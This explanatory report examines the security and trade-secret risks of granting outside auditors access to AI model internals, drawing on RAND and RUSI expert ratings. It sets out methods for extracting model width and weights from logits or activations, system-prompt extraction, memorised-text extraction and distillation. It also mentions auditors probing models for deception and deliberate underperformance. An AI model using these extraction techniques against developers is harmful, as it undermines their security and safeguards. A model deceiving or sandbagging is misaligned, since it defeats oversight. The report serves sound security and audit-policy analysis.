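# Intellectual property and security risks when outside auditors are given AI model weights, source code or training data

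## What auditors are given and what the developer stands to lose

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against a law, an industry standard, or the developer's own safety claims. Companies that build large models do most of this testing themselves, but they increasingly bring in outside auditors from non-profits, consulting firms or government institutes. These auditors can examine only what the developer shows them. The developer has reasons to show little, because the most informative material is also secret, including the model itself, its training code and its training data. If that material gets out, a competitor can skip a lot of expensive work, and an attacker can learn how to get past the model's safeguards.

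### What an auditor might ask to see

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside that function, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model. A competitor would get the product of a costly training run without paying for it. An attacker could run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply, and could train it further. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and this changes the models only superficially. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite several studies in which further training on a small number of new examples brought harmful abilities back.

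The architecture is the design of the network, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the word "skeleton" for the design without the weights, including how the model connects to the other parts of a product. When the social media company X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of what a user sees comes from accounts the user follows. A competitor wants an architecture because it shows which design worked, without the need to repeat the failed experiments that came before. An attacker cares more about the parts of the product around the model, such as which filters stand between it and the user and in what order.

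Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Unlike weights, they change with every input, so a recording of them is not a copy of the model, but it can help someone reconstruct the weights. A typical layer multiplies its input, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to give *y* = *Wx*. Someone who records *x* and *y* for enough different inputs can solve for *W*. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that a rule against sharing weights doesn't protect them by itself. They say a small subset of weights is probably harmless to share, but the products of weights and activations may let the recipient reconstruct the rest. Attackers also want activations so they can find internal states in which the model stops refusing requests.

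Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every possible next word fragment before it picks one. The model converts the scores *z* into probabilities using *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), and some developers have offered outside users the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. A competitor can use these scores for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another from its outputs, because a full list of scores contains far more information than the one word the model prints. The scores can also reveal part of the architecture, including the width of the model's internal layers. An attacker can use them to tell whether a reworded prompt has moved the model closer to complying, even while it still refuses.

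The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. It is short, but a competitor may learn from it how the developer shapes a product's tone and behavior. An attacker can study the exact wording of the rules to look for gaps in them.

Source code covers the programs that train, run and test the model, and the software that lets it use tools. Training code includes settings that engineers have tuned by trial and error, which takes weeks or months for fine-tuning (further training on new examples) alone. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product, more so than the data or the architecture, because it shows how to rebuild the product. The training procedure can also cause harm. Around 2017 Facebook's news feed gave a "reaction" emoji five times the weight of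 a "like", which pushed angry and misleading posts up the feed. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an early audit of the training objective might have made Facebook justify or drop that choice.

The last item is the training-data pipeline, which includes the code, sources and filtering rules that turn raw data into what a model is trained on. Rivals could copy it. Attackers could learn which dangerous topics got past the filters, and so which knowledge to try to extract from the model. They could also reuse the hostile prompts that developers use in safety training. Auditors have good uses for the same data. For example, outside researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had missed.

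### Kinds of access

Auditors' terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, they send inputs to the model and read the outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities or a portion of the activations. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, and lets auditors train the model further. Casper and colleagues add two terms. De facto white-box access lets auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but not copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documents and internal test results associated with the model.

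How much of this access an audit needs is disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests, which only query the model, miss rare failures and planted triggers because there are too many possible inputs to search. In 2021 Google, lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, a claim the same paper calls unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur would make black-box access the minimum, because its results concern the model that people will use and because one test can serve many systems, and they would add deeper access where the audit question requires it. They also note that, resources aside, stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

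Access can also be divided into read and write access, a distinction that cuts across these terms. Read access lets an auditor inspect a model's internals, and write access lets them change those internals, for example by fine-tuning the model or overwriting its activations partway through an answer. Read access can carry the greater risk of theft. An auditor who reads all the weights has copied them, which is the worst theft a developer can suffer, while one who fine-tunes the model on the developer's own servers never needs a copy. The risk from write access is that it can produce a model with its safeguards removed and a record of how to remove them.

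### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to sort these options into packages. It proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; versions saved during training; a version without harmlessness training; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines; direct access to the filters |
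| Information | System prompt; tools and permissions; topics in and out of the training data; design and performance of safety filters; brief statements about internal tests | Tool configurations; settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed breakdown of the training data and its curation; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; safety training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
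| When it fits | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step-changes in capability where the release decision depends on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can support white-box work |

(Gradients are numbers that show how a small change in each weight or activation would change the output.)

The levels follow the wording of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the meaning of that word open. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 corresponds to the code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to something "more innovative", and they expect this mapping to shift.

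Even AL1 access is more sensitive than it looks, because it can involve a model without its harmlessness training and with the filters off. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. At the other end, AL3 does not involve handing over the weights. In practice it is close to the de facto white-box access described above.

They think the leading companies can clearly reach AL2, and that existing technical and legal safeguards can handle the risks. Practice fell short of that level in January 2026. No outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, and no leading company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. Two of the auditors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with the model.

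### What the developer can lose, and how

Giving auditors access can put a developer's intellectual property and security at risk. The intellectual property at risk is mostly trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If a rival learns how a company filters its data, only that company is harmed, but an attacker who learns how to defeat a model's safeguards can use the model to harm other people. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, lists risks to trade secrets, to the controls that prevent misuse, and to the privacy of people whose data an auditor sees in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024).

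Intellectual property losses and security losses don't always occur together. The threshold at which a filter blocks an answer has little commercial value but is very useful to an attacker, while a company's method for removing duplicates from its data is commercially valuable but of little use to an attacker. Leaked weights cause both losses in full.

A developer can lose secrets in two ways. An auditor, or someone who has broken into an auditor's computer, can copy an artefact, either directly or by rebuilding it from an interface's outputs. Auditors can also remember what they learned. They can't memorise a set of weights, but they can remember how many layers a model has, that a certain mixture of data worked, or that a filter fails on a certain kind of prompt. The usual protections, such as servers that the weights never leave, limit copying but do very little about what auditors remember.

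Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass on this kind of tacit knowledge. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may be a bigger source of leaks, since AI companies regularly try to recruit researchers from competitors. That seems right, but they compare the two risks without measuring either. They also concede that, without outside legal structures, it is unclear whether a company can enforce its rules on a visiting auditor as firmly as on its own staff.

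### The accord and its deadline

Until recently, a developer could decide on auditors' access case by case, or refuse it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general), a one-page set of voluntary commitments that includes working with an independent external auditor. On 3 December, the administration met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. The companies agreed to hire that auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are also to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*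 that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The accord also does not specify what auditors may see. Its clause on auditors, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for independent assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" but does not mention access. The accord sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test and names no auditors, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. To judge whether a company's monitoring works, an auditor needs to know how it works, which is information an attacker would pay for.

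New California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Anthropic has already gone well past AL1. In September 2026 it announced that evaluators led by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reported that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The evaluators are to have "access comparable to an employee's". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* adds that, according to Anthropic, no industry standards yet exist for this level of access, and that Accenture remains free to work with other developers. Accenture may therefore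 end up with employee-level access to several rivals, which would make it easier for know-how to pass between them.

### An auditor's request

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and an auditor wants to find out whether it deceives its users or testers. The auditor asks for the system prompt, a sample of the training data and read-only access to the model's activations.

The auditor can use the activations to train a probe, a small classifier that looks for internal patterns typical of dishonest answers or of deliberate underperformance on a test. The system prompt shows whether the model withheld something because the developer instructed it to. The data sample helps the auditor check whether the model saw the test, or similar tests, during training, in which case a clean result means little. Apollo Research had a similar concern about the low deception rates it measured in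 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The request is modest. It covers the system prompt, inner activations and a sample of the training data, but no weights or write access. Even so, it doesn't fit any one access level. The system prompt belongs to AL1. Charnock and colleagues class observing inner activations as grey-box access, but their levels don't include activations until AL3. They put querying the training data in their most comprehensive tier of disclosure. The risk to the developer also varies by item. An attacker would want the system prompt, and the auditor will remember its gist whatever the contract says. The activations matter mainly to someone trying to reconstruct the model, and only in bulk, as files. The data sample could help a competitor or an attacker, and a careful reader could retain much of its value without copying a line. The developer could refuse the whole request, grant all of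 it, or let the auditor run the probe on the company's own servers and take away only the scores.

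## Expert ratings of the risk by type of access

A developer choosing among those answers would want to know how often material shown to auditors leaks, but there is no comprehensive public record of such incidents. The available evidence is expert judgement, mostly gathered by think tanks that asked people who build, attack and test AI systems how dangerous they consider each kind of access.

### Routes to the weights that need no auditor

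*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. RAND included a method if its researchers found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on the method thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public.

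Most of the routes are well known in computer security. Intruders can exploit software flaws, steal or guess passwords, or look for a less protected copy of the file. They can leave a rigged USB cable for someone to find, which costs about $180 and gives them remote control of any computer it is plugged into. They can bribe or blackmail staff, or train a spy to apply for a job. The most extreme route is a military takeover of the building.

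Only one of the 38 attack routes RAND lists describes anything like an auditor. Under attacks on a company's suppliers, it includes "vendors with access to information", meaning outside firms that hold the company's data or can log in to its systems. RAND's example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen login to reach tens of millions of personnel records. The other 37 routes would threaten a developer even if it had never let an auditor in. Auditors still add some risk, since each one is another person who could be bribed and another login that could be stolen. But a developer that refuses auditors for fear of theft should be able to explain what it is doing about the other routes.

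RAND also asked experts to rate how feasible each route is, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker. The weakest is roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and $1,000. The strongest has about 1,000 specialists, years of time and up to $1 billion. Each score represents the chance that a single operation gets the attacker one step closer to the weights at an average technology company with ordinary security. The experts largely agreed about hacking and about the weaker attackers, but their answers varied widely on break-ins, suppliers and human spies. An attack through an auditor would probably involve a supplier or a spy.

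### The RUSI taskforce

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers what can go wrong when a developer deliberately gives outsiders access, whereas RAND studied how thieves get in. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which set up a taskforce on the subject. The study draws on three online workshops the taskforce held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations, which together involved 39 experts from AI companies, auditing organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

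Google supported the project, and staff of AI companies took part in it. Developers have a reason to call access dangerous and auditors have a reason to call it safe, so it would help to know how each group rated the risks. Hurel and colleagues give only one rating for each combination of access and risk, with no range or breakdown by group, so readers can't tell whether the participants agreed or compromised. However, they conclude that blanket restrictions are the wrong response, which goes against the interests of a developer hoping to keep auditors out.

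The study covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It considers access by auditing companies and independent researchers, but not by government regulators or law enforcement. It is therefore unclear whether the ratings apply to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but doesn't regulate them.

The paper identifies seven risks. Model theft means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's training methods, data pipelines and safety techniques to build something similar. Model manipulation means changing the model, for instance by poisoning its training data, removing its safeguards or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). These changes last and affect everyone who later uses the model.

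A jailbreak uses wording that gets past a model's safeguards. It does not change the model, and its effect ends with the session. The same heading covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read.

Accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence are ordinary information security failures. Someone leaves sensitive files where others can find them, an attacker steals an auditor's login, or an account keeps working after the audit ends. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts also make every other risk worse, because they give an auditor's access to someone the developer never vetted.

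Besides these seven, the paper lists weaponisation as an outcome. Weaponisation means using the model's abilities to do harm, such as by automating part of a cyberattack.

For each risk, the study lists the likely culprits, who are nearly always states, criminals, competitors or insiders. Auditors appear once, under access persistence, as "compromised third-party evaluators". The study therefore deals mainly with other people exploiting an auditor's access, and much less with auditors who set out to steal.

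### The Access–Risk Matrix

The Access–Risk Matrix gives a rating for how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. High means that the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. Medium means that the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism. Low means that its contribution is indirect or limited. A high rating is a judgement about how much an attack depends on the access, not about how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do.

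The full grid also covers evaluation results, the tools connected to the model and the computers it runs on. These are the ratings for the five kinds of access that matter most here, with a dash where the authors consider the risk not applicable:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Writing internals | Configuration, including system prompts | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
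| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | – | High |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | – | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
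| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | Medium | – |

Write access is rated the riskiest, with four high ratings. If the account stays open, an attacker can tamper with the model again. The rating for theft is only medium because a thief needs to read the weights, not change them. The high rating for manipulation also depends on what happens to the altered model. If an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, no customer uses the altered model. The risk is more serious if the altered version ends up in the product.

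Training data is rated high for capability reconstruction because, according to the paper, methods, pipelines and alignment techniques are "the blueprint" of a model. It is also rated high for accidental exposure. The dash under theft makes sense because a dataset can't be run as a model.

In the matrix, query access has a high risk rating for jailbreaks, because people find them by asking the model questions, and a medium rating for theft, because an attacker can train another model on the answers (distillation). An account that stays open for a long time gives an attacker more answers to train on. If the model is already on sale, an auditor adds little risk, because any paying customer can do most of this. An auditor adds more risk when querying an unreleased model or one with its filters switched off. The matrix has a single row for all of these cases, which is probably its biggest weakness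 for anyone deciding about black-box access.

Hurel and colleagues rank write access as the riskiest type overall, and querying and evaluation results as the least risky. Their own ratings support the top of that ranking better than the bottom. If a high counts for three points, a medium for two and a low for one, writing internals scores 18, access to the computing infrastructure 16, reading internals 14, querying and training data 13 each, evaluation results 11 and configuration 9. These totals are crude, because a high for jailbreaks and a high for theft aren't the same amount of harm. Still, it is hard to see why querying should rank as less risky than configuration, which has no high ratings.

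The paper presents its ratings as indicative rather than conclusive, with the expectation that others will revise them. According to the paper, some of the threats are hypothetical, inferred from how the models are built, and companies disclose few incidents. The real cases it cites come largely from outside audits. The matrix therefore doesn't show how often audits go wrong, or whether the risk outweighs what an audit would find. It is useful as a checklist of which risks to consider first. For a developer about to share training data, it puts rivals and misplaced files ahead of jailbreaks. The paper calls for the industry to collect data from real audits and use it to correct the ratings, which would be a large improvement.

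### The auditor's request, cell by cell

The auditor who wants to test a model for deception has asked for the system prompt, a sample of the training data and read-only access to activations, each of which is in a different column of the table.

The system prompt falls under configuration, where theft, reconstruction and weaponisation don't apply and manipulation is rated low. Jailbreaking is rated medium because an attacker who knows the exact instructions can write an injection aimed at them, and accidental exposure is rated medium because the prompt itself may leak. Stolen logins and lingering access are also rated medium, because of badly set up accounts on the system that holds the settings. If the developer shares the prompt as a document instead, there is no such account, so jailbreaks and leaks are the main risks.

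Theft and access persistence don't apply to the data sample. The risk of reconstruction is rated high, but that rating is based on access to the whole pipeline. A rival would learn much less from a thousand random documents than from a list of sources and the proportions in which the developer mixed them. Manipulation is rated medium because someone who knows where the data comes from could plant poisoned text there. Weaponisation and stolen logins are also rated medium, and accidental exposure is rated high. Jailbreaks are rated low, which seems an underestimate if the sample includes the hostile prompts from safety training.

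Activations come under reading internals, in the same row as weights and architecture. The row is rated high for theft and accidental exposure, mostly because of the weights. The reasons given include direct copying of the weights and a weights file left in badly configured cloud storage. For an auditor who asks only for activations, medium or low would fit the paper's own definitions better, because activations alone expose the weights only in bulk. Reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation and stolen logins are all rated medium. Manipulation doesn't apply, since the auditor can't change anything.

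The paper also marks access persistence as not applicable to this type of access, which looks like an oversight. It rates persistence as a medium risk for querying because information can accumulate through a long-lived account, and the same would be true of an account that can record activations.

This request has four high ratings in the grid, as many as write access. Two of them are really about weights, and the other two are both for the data sample. If the developer wants to bargain over one item, the data sample makes the most sense.

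### Leaks of know-how

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the data sample deserves attention. It extends RAND's 2024 catalogue from weights to know-how, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This definition excludes raw datasets but includes methods of cleaning and selecting data. It argues that stolen know-how can be more valuable than a stolen model, because a thief with the training recipe can use it for every later model they build, provided they have the computers, data and engineers, whereas stolen weights give them only one model to run and adapt. That makes a rival developer a more worrying recipient of the data sample than a criminal gang. The know-how also loses value as others make the same discovery, sometimes within weeks. The RUSI ratings don't vary with the age of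 the material, though a two-year-old sample is presumably safer to share than last month's.

The new catalogue has 44 routes, of which 38 come from the earlier framework and six are specific to know-how. These six include former employees, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and conversations in which a spy coaxes a researcher into saying too much. Twenty experts rated the routes, either at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 or in writing, and were most worried about human spying and careless talk. They thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees and exposed passwords. An auditor who has seen a developer's data methods and then goes on to another job is in much the same position as a former employee.

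These experts also disagreed by professional background. Some from cybersecurity doubted that elaborate physical protection, such as soundproofed and shielded rooms, was worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought it essential against foreign states. The ratings from RUSI's 39 experts therefore depend partly on who was invited.

Nearly all of RAND's experts agreed on compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups of staff so that nobody sees too much. At the second-highest of the report's five security levels, no single insider should be able to reach a complete set of the company's insights. This is awkward for audits, because an auditor looking for deception wants to see the prompt, the data and the activations side by side, so that each can help to interpret the others. Hardly any employee of a company organised this way would be allowed to see all three.

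## Experiments on recovering hidden parts of a model from limited access

The RAND and RUSI ratings are judgements, but for some kinds of access, researchers have measured how much a person can work out beyond what the developer meant to show. They did most of this work as ordinary customers with paid accounts, so an auditor with the same access could do at least as well. Developers need to know how much easier an auditor's extra access makes it to recover hidden information.

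### What logits give away

In its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden vector *g* by a fixed table of weights *W* to produce the logits, *z* = *Wg*. The hidden vector is a list of *h* numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input, and *h* is the model's width. *W* has one row for each token, or word fragment, in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

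This means logits can vary in far fewer ways than their number suggests. Take a toy model with a width of 1, a vocabulary of three tokens and *W* = (1, 2, 3). Its logits are always a multiple of (1, 2, 3), such as (2, 4, 6) or (5, 10, 15). Someone who has never seen *W* can notice that every response lies on the same line and conclude that the width is 1. In a real model the responses fill a space of *h* dimensions. If *n* responses form the columns of a table *Q*, then *Q* = *WH*, where *H* holds the *n* hidden vectors. The rank of *Q*, the largest number of columns of which none is a mixture of the others, can't exceed *h*, and in practice it reaches *h* once there are enough responses.

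Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to measure models' widths in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Because rounding errors keep any column from being an exact mixture of the others, they applied singular value decomposition, a standard method that sorts the directions in a dataset by how much the data varies along each. The width is the number of directions before the variation suddenly drops to the level of rounding noise. They tested the method on six open models whose widths they knew. For one with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047. The one apparent failure was GPT-2 Small, where they got 757 instead of 768, but that model actually uses only 757 dimensions.

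The same calculation also yields *W*, but only as *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix. More queries don't help, because a model with the last layer *WG* and hidden vectors *G*⁻¹*g* would give exactly the same logits: (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*g*) = *Wg*.

The researchers knew of no commercial provider that showed customers the full list of logits. OpenAI and Google did offer log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and a logit bias setting, which raises or lowers the scores of tokens the customer picks. A customer could combine the two features to work out the full list. OpenAI allowed the researchers to try this on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

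| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.001 after allowing for *G*.

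The last layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. The width is more interesting to a competitor because it is a clue to the model's total size. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because the model applies nonlinear functions between layers and the rank argument fails there.

According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023, Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because Carlini and colleagues also had versions that used no log-probabilities and cost roughly ten times as much. Anthropic had never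 offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same leak independently, viewed it more favorably. The space that a model's logits fill works as a signature, which customers can use to notice when a provider has quietly changed the model and auditors can use without seeing the weights. They thought these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, and that providers didn't need to change their interfaces.

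Auditors at AL2, the middle access level, get log-probabilities and some control over how the model picks words. Depending on what that control includes, this may be close to the combination that Google and OpenAI have since restricted for customers. An AL3 auditor gets complete logits and needs only slightly more than *h* responses to calculate the model's width. For ada that would have been just over 1,000, whereas the researchers needed up to two million queries through the public interface. But an AL3 auditor also gets activations, and can learn the width by counting the numbers in one of them. The rank calculation therefore matters most when a developer gives an auditor scores but wants to keep the architecture secret.

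Logits can also reveal information about the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's logits could predict features of an input that nobody had asked the model about. They did better than chance even with only the 20 highest logits and as few as 100 training examples, though their predictions could still be far from reliable. A developer that gives an auditor logits from customers' conversations, with the text removed, shouldn't assume that the records are anonymous.

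### From activations to weights

Customers can't eliminate the unknown table *G* because they see only the last layer's output. An auditor who also sees the hidden vectors entering that layer can solve for its weights *W* exactly, and the same is true of any layer that computes *y* = *Wx*.

Suppose the secret weights are

*W* = [[2, 1], [0, 3]],

with the first row 2, 1 and the second row 0, 3. The auditor doesn't know this, but can record activations. For the input (1, 0) the layer gives (2·1 + 1·0, 0·1 + 3·0) = (2, 0). For the input (1, 1) it gives (2 + 1, 0 + 3) = (3, 3). The first result is already the first column of *W*, because an input of (1, 0) picks out that column. Subtracting the first pair from the second shows what the layer would do with (0, 1), which is (3, 3) − (2, 0) = (1, 3), and that's the second column. The auditor now has all four weights without anyone having shared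 one.

For larger layers, the auditor puts the inputs into the columns of a table *X* and the outputs into the columns of a table *Y*. Then *Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹. The inverse exists only if the inputs are linearly independent. If the second input had been (2, 0), the output would have been (4, 0), and the auditor would have learned nothing about the second column of *W*.

The example shows why Casper and colleagues warn that withholding the weights isn't enough to prevent reconstruction.

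A square layer in a model 4,096 wide has about 17 million weights. To solve for them, an auditor would need 4,096 independent pairs of *x* and *y*. The model computes a new pair for every token, so one long document could supply them all. Those pairs contain about 34 million numbers, twice as many as the layer itself, whereas a probe's verdict on an answer is a single number. Reconstruction doesn't need many queries, but it does need at least as much recorded data as the weights it recovers, so limits on outgoing data are an obvious defence.

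Recovering weights is also harder in real networks than in the example. The auditor has to see the input and output of the same multiplication, but activations are typically recorded between blocks of layers, and each block alternates several multiplications with other functions. Pairs recorded there can't be solved in one step. In the running example, an auditor testing for deception could train a probe on activations from a single point in the network, which would provide an *x* without its *y*. The developer can share these activations with much less worry than a full recording.

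Auditors could also try to recover parts of a model from its gradients, which AL3 includes too. Carlini and colleagues recount that Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 how to rebuild a small two-layer network almost bit for bit from its gradients, and that later researchers did the same for somewhat deeper networks from outputs alone. These methods don't work on commercial language models. Customers can only send tokens, so they can't change an input by a tiny amount, and providers return rounded scores. The models are also far larger and contain parts that the methods can't handle. An auditor who can read gradients at full precision and write numbers directly into the network would avoid the first two obstacles. The other two, size and unsupported parts, would remain and are probably harder to overcome.

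Letting auditors work on the developer's machines carries its own, smaller risk. According to Carlini and colleagues, Wei and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. An auditor could in principle use this method to learn part of the architecture without permission to see it.

### System prompts

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that coding agents got all 41 models tested to reveal their system prompts, including closed models such as OpenAI's o1 and open ones such as Microsoft's Phi-4. The agents recovered statements about o1's identity, its core principles and their order of priority, its constraints and its wording for refusals. They recovered no order of priority or refusal wording from Phi-4 and several others.

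The scores behind the 100% success rate measure how well repeated extractions agree with each other, not how well they match the real prompt. The score for o1 was 0.89 out of 1. A model that invented the same plausible instructions every time would also score highly, so the success rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. This is a particular worry with open models, which anyone can run without a secret prompt.

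An auditor at AL1 is given the system prompt, so doesn't need to extract it. Unlike a persistent customer, the auditor has the exact wording and knows it's real, but customers could probably already do much of the same damage. A developer that refuses to show auditors its system prompt should expect to lose it anyway. But no conversation with the model can reveal settings that the model never sees, such as the threshold at which a separate filter blocks an answer.

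### Memorised training text

Models also memorise some of the text they train on. The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50.

Models pick words partly at random, so one failed attempt to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model can't produce it. A better measure is the probability of the correct continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it is about 60%. In the first case, a customer who sees only text would need around 200 attempts to expect one success. An auditor with log-probabilities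 can calculate the passage's probability from the sum of its 50 token log-probabilities.

A model can reproduce a text exactly without having memorized it, because capable models often copy or continue what is already in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) includes an example in which ChatGPT exactly reproduced a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data, and then did the same with a piece of original prose that wasn't. Researchers can account for this by running the same test on similar texts that the model can't have seen, and claiming extraction only when the probability of reproducing the target text is clearly higher. Some earlier counts of extracted text were made without this comparison and may be too high.

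That objection is hard to apply to whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tested four commercial models and got near-verbatim copies of two complete books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For most books, they recovered at least part of the first chapter before the model stopped following the text. They usually ran the procedure only once per book, and they don't claim that Claude generally memorises more than the other three.

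This kind of extraction is a poor way for a rival to learn about a training-data pipeline. It starts from a passage the person already has, so it mainly confirms that a known text was in the data, which is more useful to copyright owners. It doesn't show how the developer filtered its sources or in what proportions it mixed them.

Here a sample of the training data gives an auditor a large advantage over customers, who have to guess at what it provides. The sample contains real opening passages and their true continuations, which the auditor can compare with the model's output. If it comes with a list of sources and dates, the auditor can also choose comparison texts that were certainly not in training.

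### Distillation

Distillation doesn't recover any part of the original model. The developer of the new model, the student, chooses its architecture and trains it to give the answers that the teacher gives. For each token, training reduces the quantity

*L* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. Someone who has only the teacher's text must set *p* to 1 for the token it printed and 0 for all the rest, and so loses the extra information in the log-probabilities.

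Training one model on another's outputs works well on a small scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (October 2026). The method works better when the training data includes the stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They couldn't see its reasoning, so they trained another model to reconstruct it from the answers and the short summaries that OpenAI provides. A small open model trained with these reconstructions scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, against 68.4%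 for the same model trained on the answers alone.

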